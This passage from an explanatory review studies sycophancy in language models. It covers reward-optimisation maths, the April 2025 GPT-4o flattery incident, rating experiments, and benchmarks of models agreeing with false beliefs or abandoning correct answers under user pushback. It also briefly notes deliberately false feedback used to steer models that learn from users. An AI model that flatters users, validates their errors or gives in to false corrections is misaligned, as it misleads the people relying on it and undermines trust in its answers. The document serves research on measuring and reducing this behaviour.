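Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show how hard it was to recognise the truth and don't measure a wish to be agreed with.

The effect on trained models was mixed. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the model increasingly praised texts that users said they liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. They concluded that human preferences were part of the cause of sycophancy, and noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic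 before reinforcement learning began.

### How optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a learned reward increases agreement with a false belief. For a prompt $x$ in which the user states such a belief, $A(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ endorses it and 0 if not, so the average of $A$ is the share of answers that agree.

The formula for the optimal policy, from the first section, multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy. The new share of agreeing answers is therefore the base policy's average of $A e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z(x)$. Subtracting the old share leaves a covariance:

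$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

If the base policy's answers that agree with the user tend to have higher rewards, the covariance is positive and training increases agreement. If its corrections tend to have higher rewards, training reduces agreement.

Since every answer either agrees or doesn't, the change can also be written as

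$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among them, and $m_0$ is the average among the others. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of the rest.

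Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with a false belief, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward than disagreeing. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement (30 to 70) by $e$, which raises the share to 54%. At $\beta = 2$, the share rises to 76%. The same reward gap produces much less agreement if the base policy already gives the correct answer a high probability. If only 1% of its answers agree with the false belief at the start, training raises the share to 2.7% at $\beta = 1$ and 6.9% at $\beta = 2$.

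When rewards vary within each group, stronger training can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the 5% that explain the mistake especially well have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers still have the higher average reward, and at $\beta = 1$ their share rises from 30% to 37%. At $\beta = 2$, it falls to 13% because the excellent corrections become much more probable. Rare but excellent agreeing answers could have the opposite effect, so the average reward is a reliable guide only for weak optimisation.

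### How biased comparisons create the gap

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the gap between two answers' scores reflects how often people choose one over the other. If people choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, it scores one unit higher. If they choose it 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ can create a gap between the groups. Shapira and colleagues summarise them by their average log-odds:

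$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

If people's choices fit the model exactly and the developer has unlimited data, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still guaranteed to be positive when $B(x)$ is positive and large enough relative to the error.

The learned reward can favour correction even when users prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the bad answers' very low win rate pulls the average log-odds down to about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

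Balancing the topics or political views in the data doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is toward whatever the user believes. If people who believe a rumour prefer answers that confirm it, and people who reject the rumour prefer answers that deny it, a reward model trained on equal numbers of ratings from each group will still learn to favour agreement.

### A penalty for agreement

In the illustration, subtracting one unit from the reward of every agreeing answer restores the original 30%, whatever the value of $\beta$. More generally, Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the RLHF result, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without agreeing more often than the base policy. They prove that exactly one policy satisfies this condition. The developer obtains it by training on $r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$ with

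$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero on prompts where training would have reduced agreement anyway. It also doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing good answers of either kind.

The researchers didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. A separate penalty for each prompt would require too many resources at scale, so they also propose a single average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Both versions need a program that detects agreement, and training may reinforce forms of agreement that the program misses, such as endorsing a belief through selective framing instead of an explicit yes.

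A harder problem is that the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong. If it applied to every prompt, the model would learn to contradict people who are right. So the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and ratings from the people who hold them don't show this. Even a perfect penalty only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so a base policy that agreed with 30% of them would continue to do so.

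### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user adds a suggestion or an objection. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, then scored the answers.

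The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better. The correcting answers scored higher on the remaining prompts, so the results don't show that these reward models always favour agreement.

The researchers acknowledge that the reward models in this comparison may have favoured style rather than agreement, because a model told to support the user may also write in a more encouraging or confident way. The prompts are also imperfect, since not all of them contain a false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

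The researchers then tested whether the measured gap predicts what happens under optimisation. They used *best-of-$N$ selection*, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This changes which answer the user receives without changing any weights. Larger values of $N$ led to more sycophantic choices on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer on the others. The model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

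Best-of-$N$ depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If 30% of answers agree with the user, the rest are corrections, and every agreeing answer narrowly outscores every correction, best-of-$N$ selects a correction only when all $N$ answers are corrections. It therefore selects an agreeing answer with probability $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 76% for $N = 4$.

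### When the person who asks also rates

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might prefer agreement. A rater may find an agreeing answer kinder or more supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and consider the answer correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because an independent rater will sometimes know that the belief is wrong.

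They didn't test this conjecture. If it is right, users' ratings are more biased towards agreement than annotators' ratings, because a user always judges answers to their own question. Independent raters wouldn't solve the problem for widespread misconceptions, since many raters would share them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

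The company monitored the release over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The fuller account of 2 May describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

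According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. It calls this explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports how much each change contributed.

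Combining the rewards in this way can make agreement with a false belief more common, even if the primary reward still scores it lower than a correction. In an invented example, the primary reward scores agreement one unit below a correction, and the thumbs reward scores it one unit above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward scores agreement 0.6 units below a correction, and at $\beta = 2$ the share of responses that agree falls from 30% to 11%. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it scores agreement 0.2 units above a correction, and the share rises from 30% to 39%.

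Before the release, OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The release process also had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

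OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the release, partly through user feedback. Users may give a single flattering answer a thumbs up, but the pattern becomes obvious when they see it in many conversations.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase and publish the known limitations of each update. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities.

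### How people rate sycophantic answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured this preference in two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either supported or criticised the narrator. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers adjusted one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and another to be less sycophantic.

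In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had used the other version.

These results don't separate the wish for support from the wish for accuracy. The sycophantic answers strengthened people's belief that they were right, which gave them reason to consider a supportive answer accurate as well as pleasant. The researchers also collected the ratings straight after the exchange. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings of the misleading chatbot fell once people learned what they had bought, but someone who never apologises to a friend may never find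 out what an apology would have achieved.

The participants' willingness to return is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If a developer measures satisfaction by whether people come back, sycophantic answers may score well on that measure too. Asking users months later how a decision turned out would be a better test, at least when they can tell.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* looks at conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. When this potential was moderate or severe, a larger share of users' ratings were thumbs up than across all rated conversations. This held across subjects such as work and relationships.

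This comparison is less conclusive than an experiment. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. The comparison also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. People who have such conversations may give more positive ratings in general.

### How large the preference is

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of human choices between answers and found a weaker preference for agreement than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The table compares the answers people preferred with those they rejected.

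| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and its designers wanted it to represent diverse values. The other two datasets come from crowdworkers acting as users and from visitors to the Chatbot Arena website.

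People often preferred agreement when the user was right. For correct factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. For wrong claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about self-rating, since people there rate answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, participants and the models they compare, so this is only weak evidence for it.

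Optimisation can amplify a small preference for agreement. In the pairs from the Anthropic data where one answer agreed more than the other, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If they had the same bias on a false belief, the share of agreeing answers in the illustration would rise from 30% to 38% at $\beta = 1$ and 55% at $\beta = 3$. A reward model might also learn to reward agreement from the many examples with correct claims, and then reward agreement with false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't train models on the data to test it.

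### Sycophancy in recent models

The same researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with several Claude models near the low end. The messages were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't show how often these models flatter people in ordinary use. But the wide range shows that developers can make sycophancy rare even on difficult messages.

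The models wrongly agreed in 34.2% of cases when the message suggested that the user did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The models were therefore less likely to correct the users who seemed least likely to reward a correction.

When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, the average rate of agreement rose by 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, but products with a memory feature also give the model information about its user. That information can make a model more sycophantic without any change to its weights.

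### Evidence against human feedback as the main cause

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that models become sycophantic mainly before developers train them on preferences. They tested three families of small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example answers, and preference training follows.

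The table shows sycophancy scores at these three stages. The tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it adopts the user's opinions, and how often it gives overly supportive personal advice.

| Test | SmolLM3 (3B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
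| Adopting opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Supportive advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the advice test, raising scores by 27 to 35 points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points in a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

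The researchers also searched the training data for sycophancy. In each model's internal activity, they identified a pattern that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly different datasets activated it. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Many of the texts that strongly activated the pattern involved personas and cheerful words such as "glad", so the measure may partly reflect tone.

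These findings don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour it. Much of the supervised data also came from larger commercial models already trained on preferences, so the small models could have learned sycophancy by copying the larger models' answers. The study also didn't test training on feedback from a product's own users, which OpenAI added for GPT-4o.

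The mixed results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory better than their paper's title suggests. In this theory, preference training increases agreement on some prompts and reduces it on others, depending on the reward gap, and they found both effects in their own tests. The theory describes how training changes the rate of agreement but doesn't explain why the base policy agrees in the first place.

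Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of that starting rate to the base model. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim that one of the options was right, and measured how far the claim shifted the model's probabilities. Counting changed answers would not isolate the claim's influence, because the count also depends on how strongly the model favoured its original answer. For example, if a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 units, a model that favoured its original answer by 1 unit will change it, but a model that favoured it by 3 will not, even though the claim influenced both equally.

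Every base model already gave more weight to a claim by a professor than to one by an unreliable source, probably because what an expert says in ordinary text is a good guide to what follows. The base models mostly did not give way when a user objected during a conversation. That behavior appeared in later training. Yang and colleagues found that base models also gave way at high rates, but their simulated users argued at greater length and often supplied an alternative answer.

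Replacing human raters with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, that their screening had linked to sycophancy. The request didn't mention agreement, but the instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

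For each quality, they then trained a small model on the judge's scores twice, once with instructions that emphasised the quality and once with instructions that emphasised its opposite. In all 20 cases, the rate of inappropriate agreement was higher when the quality was emphasised, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9% for the opposite. The effect was modest even though the researchers had chosen the qualities to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

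## When the user's correction is wrong

Suppose the assistant correctly converts the shop's order times from UTC, and the owner replies, "That's wrong, the times are already in California time." This mistaken correction looks much like the earlier complaint about the column name, which was right. If the assistant accepts both, it will fix the column name but break the time conversion.

### The four cases

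The first answer can be right or wrong, and after an objection the model can keep it or change it.

| First answer | Model keeps it | Model changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | It resists a false correction | It abandons the truth |
| Wrong | It keeps the error | It repairs the error, if the new answer is right |

A test that contains only valid corrections gives a perfect score to a model that always adopts the user's suggestion, even though that model fails whenever the suggestion is wrong. A model that never changes its answer passes only when the suggestion is wrong, so a test has to measure responses to both valid and wrong corrections.

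*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) uses two rates. $F$ is the share of right answers that a model abandons after the user suggests a wrong one. $U$ is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with the right one after the user suggests it. The difference, $S = U - F$, is the model's *selectivity*, which is zero for a model that always accepts the user's suggestion and for one that never does. The table shows six of the ten models that the paper compares on multiple-choice questions.

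| Model | Abandons right answers ($F$) | Accepts valid corrections ($U$) | Selectivity ($S$, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every valid correction, but also nearly half of the false ones. GPT-4o mini rarely abandoned a right answer, but it also rejected more than two-thirds of the valid corrections, so a test that counts only abandoned right answers would overrate it.

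### Early tests

Sharma and colleagues (2023) challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that they often gave up correct answers. *Are You Sure?* (Laban and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test, the FlipFlop experiment. Models changed 46% of their answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). Laban and colleagues measured the change in accuracy, and warned that a model that never changed its answer would get the best possible score.

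*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. The model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, which the paper calls progressive sycophancy, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%, called regressive sycophancy. The headline figure of 58% combines the two. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this gives the same label to correcting an error and giving in to pressure.

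These figures are shares of all cases, so they don't show how selective the models were. If 60% of the first answers had been wrong, the models would have repaired 73% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37% of their right ones. If half had been wrong, they would have repaired 87% and abandoned 29%.

The wording of the objection also affects how often the model yields. SycEval reported more yielding when the user objected before the model answered than after. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the weaker objections named an alternative answer only in the "before" version. In their tests on small models, naming an answer made replies follow the user more often, by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, three of the five comparisons reversed.

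Some newer studies still measure only half of the test. Yang and colleagues, whose sycophancy scores at different training stages appear in the previous section, measured only regressive changes. A lower score in their test could mean that training made a model better at judging objections, or just less likely to change its answer whether or not the objection is right.

### Newer models

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four leading models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged their answers with short messages such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" After a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 right answers to 49, because it abandoned 93 right answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of its 169 right answers and corrected 11 of its 31 wrong ones. Neither challenge contained information about the question, so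 a model could correct an error only by finding it itself.

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found almost the reverse for Claude, which kept 98% of its right answers to answerable questions when users questioned them. GPT kept over 99%, and DeepSeek kept between 57% and 69%. Claude also kept more than half of its wrong answers, replaced another 20% to 29% with different wrong answers, and corrected at most 24%. The two studies used different questions and challenges, and probably different versions of Claude, so neither figure describes how Claude responds to objections in general.

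*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) explains some of this disagreement. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and ran each conversation with and without the user's objection so they could subtract the changes a model makes just because it is asked again. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across the models, sensitivity to opinions was almost unrelated to sensitivity to disputes, so a model's rank on one doesn't predict its rank on the other.

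The moral questions had no answer key, so the researchers also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When a user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 points. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily, by 16.5 points.

Sonnet usually redid the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its replies showed calculations, but under most of the politely worded objections 70% to 91% did, and the great majority of those replies ended on the right side. When Haiku replied to the opposing opinion without showing calculations, it changed sides 98% of the time. An overall rate of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet correcting its errors from Haiku giving in to the objection.

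### Resistance and responsiveness

Training models to resist wrong corrections can also make them ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", and the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers. When a model answered incorrectly, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right answer, and the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. They corrected only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal claim.

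The researchers then trained the models with preference pairs that favoured keeping a right answer under pressure. On fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 33 points, but it also reduced its use of the evidence by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training for both goals at once improved both in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The parts of the network that drive yielding and the use of evidence overlap considerably, which may explain why it is hard to suppress one without the other.

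### How yielding enters the weights

When a user talks a model out of a correct answer, the error affects only that conversation unless the developer trains on it, in which case other users may get the wrong answer too. An edit that replaces a true statement with a false one produces a preference pair that favors the false version. A thumbs down on a correct program makes the model less likely to produce that program again, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

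Self-distillation takes the model's own knowledge into account because its training target is the hindsight policy, which is the same model after it has read the user's next message. A model that rejects a false correction therefore learns nothing from it, but a model that accepts one is trained toward the user's error.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The model gives the true answer, that the order times are in UTC, a probability of 0.9. The owner objects, and with the objection in the prompt the hindsight policy gives the true answer only 0.4. The advantage of the true answer is

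$$A = \log\frac{0.4}{0.9} = -0.81$$

Training therefore lowers the probability of the true answer. The false answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under the hindsight policy, so its advantage is $\log(0.6/0.1) = +1.79$. If training matched that policy completely, the next owner with the same question would get the true answer 40% of the time.

One update changes the model much less than that, but the other users may do nothing to reverse it. If nine owners accept the correct program and close the window, their conversations produce no update, and the one false correction is the only training signal on the question.

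There would be no update if the hindsight policy had stayed at 0.9, because $\log(0.9/0.9)$ is zero. It might stay at 0.9 if the model could see the file's UTC label, or if it had learned to distinguish an assertion from evidence. The developer could also remove the user's message before training.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* found that the advantages stayed close to zero when users changed the subject, but this result doesn't show what happens when a correction is relevant but false. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals, and suggests that the hindsight prompt include principles for interpreting feedback. The prompt doesn't currently mention that the user could be mistaken.

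### Mistakes, preferences and deliberate falsehoods

Users make false corrections for different reasons. The shop owner who insists on California time is making an honest mistake. An owner who writes "No, that's wrong, the months should run across the top" is stating a preference, which the assistant should follow for that owner without treating the original layout as an error. Another user may knowingly object to a true statement, for example to make the assistant recommend a particular product. Researchers treat deliberately misleading feedback as a security risk because people could use it to steer a model that learns from its users.

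Users may often make honest mistakes when they correct an assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) measured how often people disputed an assistant's position and used a language model to judge whether that position was correct.

| What the assistant did | Users pushed back when it was right | Users pushed back when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
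| Agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Whether users pushed back depended more on whether the assistant had disagreed with them than on whether it was right. Suppose the assistant is right in 80% of its disagreements with users. At these rates of pushback, only about 24% of the users who push back have a valid complaint, barely more than the 20% of disagreements in which the assistant is wrong. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the share of valid complaints would fall to 6%.

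This analysis was exploratory, and its judge was imperfect. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the disagreements instead, users pushed back in 14% of the cases where the assistant was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, about a third of the complaints in the 80% example would be valid.

A language model playing the user behaved differently, challenging the assistant's disagreements 21.1% of the time when the assistant was right and 48.8% of the time when it was wrong. Training experiments with simulated users may therefore make corrections look more trustworthy than they would be in a real product.

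### Checking the correction

The most direct way to filter out wrong corrections is to check them against something other than the user's word. The developer's system could read the file's label, or run the program on an order whose local time is known, and reject the owner's claim. Shapira and colleagues note that rewards from software tests or proof checkers can track correctness directly, unlike rewards learned from preferences. But many disputed answers, such as advice about a friendship, can't be tested this way. The source used for the check can also be wrong. If the shop's software had labelled California times as UTC, a check against the label would reject a valid correction.

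A model can do some of the checking itself, as Sonnet 4.6 did when it recalculated, but it may trust a bad argument. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet wrong answers supported by a derivation with one corrupted step. When a user disputed these answers, Sonnet was 29 to 41 points less likely to give them up than it was to give up wrong answers with no derivation.

*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more likely to yield to an objection in conversation than to the same material in an evaluation task. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), they build the objection from a conflicting answer to the same question. A filter for wrong corrections would probably do better to have the model compare the two answers in an evaluation task than to continue the conversation and see whether it gives in.

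Such a filter still tends to fail where corrections are most valuable. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues described earlier, a judge was less accurate on errors that it could not have fixed without the user's feedback. If a developer keeps only the corrections that the model already agrees with, the model will learn little from them.

### Counting and weighting users

Requiring several users to agree removes isolated mistakes and many personal preferences. If each user is independently right 60% of the time, the majority view among 11 users is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 users about 98% of the time.

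When most users share a misconception, adding more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If only 40% of users know the right answer, a majority vote of 11 users is right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 users is right only about 2% of the time.

A vote can also overrule the one expert who noticed an error. Suppose 100 owners receive the original program, which ignores time zones, and 95 approve while five complain. The five are right, but they lose the vote. Most of the 95 never checked the times, so their approval is almost no evidence that the times are correct.

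Users' mistakes are also not independent, since people read the same websites and repeat the same rumours. Nee and colleagues use a rough formula for how many independent voters a group of $N$ is worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Seven language models with a correlation of 0.285 count as 2.58 independent ones. With the same correlation, a million users would count as only about 3.5 independent users, because the formula approaches $1/\rho$ as the group grows. Nobody has measured this correlation for the corrections that users send to chat assistants, so the example shows only how quickly a shared error reduces the benefit of having more users.

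Weighting users by reliability can keep the expert from being outvoted. The method Nee and colleagues used for models gives each voter a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the voter is right, and ignores voters with $p$ below one half. A specialist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the specialist outvotes seven laypeople.

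A simple plurality vote among the seven models was right on 88.6% of questions, while the best single model was right on 95.3%. Weighting the votes by reliability raised accuracy to 96.2%. At least one model had the right answer on 99.8% of questions, so even the weighted vote rejected some correct answers.

Applying this to users is harder. The researchers estimated each model's reliability from questions with known answers, but most users of a chat product rarely give feedback, and few of their corrections are independently checked. Reliability also varies by subject. The shop owner was right about the column name and wrong about the time zone, so a good record on one subject should count for little on another. If the developer instead estimates reliability from how often a user agrees with other users, an expert who catches a common misconception gets a low weight.

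### Keeping preferences personal

A memory feature suits the owner who wants months across the top, because the preference then affects only that owner's conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that some feedback applied only to the person who gave it, and a memory feature would also keep much of that feedback out of the shared model.

The developer first has to recognise the preference, which is difficult when the user phrases it as a correction. If the system stores a user's factual error as a preference, it protects other users but repeats the error for that user. For example, the mistaken note "order times are in California time" would cause errors in every later program for this shop.

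Stored information about users can also encourage agreement more generally. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier interactions can have this effect, and *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether long-term memories make answers sycophantic or leak into unrelated subjects. A more cautious note would record that the owner *says* the times are in California time but the file is labeled UTC, which gives the model a reason to check before it writes the next program.

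## Ways to find the errors that users miss

The label in the orders file shows that the times are in UTC. Reactions from a thousand more shop owners who believe the times are in California time would not reveal the error, because those reactions don't contain that information. A method for finding unnoticed errors has to add information that users lacked, or direct somebody's attention to information they had but did not examine.

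### Expert audits of random answers

A developer can ask experts to examine answers that nobody complained about. Suppose it picks 400 such answers at random and the experts find an error in 24 of them. The estimated error rate is 24/400, or 6%. Another 400 answers would have given a slightly different figure, and a 95% interval allows for this:

$$0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{400}} = 0.06 \pm 0.023$$

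The true rate is therefore probably between about 4% and 8%. Of a million answers that drew no complaint, between 37,000 and 83,000 would contain an error.

The precision of an audit's estimated error rate depends on how many answers the experts read, and hardly at all on how many users the product has. Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked a random sample of 40 of the software bugs it collected and judged 37 valid, which is 92.5%, with a confidence interval from about 80% to 97%. Even if experts found no errors in 400 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 answers in a million.

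Reading complaints cannot show what share of errors users report. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 answers, 200 were wrong and users complained about 85. Experts who read all the complaints would confirm those 85 errors but learn nothing about the other 115. If they also audited 400 of the 915 answers without a complaint, they would find about 50 errors. Scaling that count to all 915 answers and adding the 85 reported errors would show that users report a little over 40% of errors.

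Experts also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise a share $s$ of the wrong answers and wrongly mark a share $f$ of the right ones. If the true error rate is $p$, the rate they report is $q = sp + f(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

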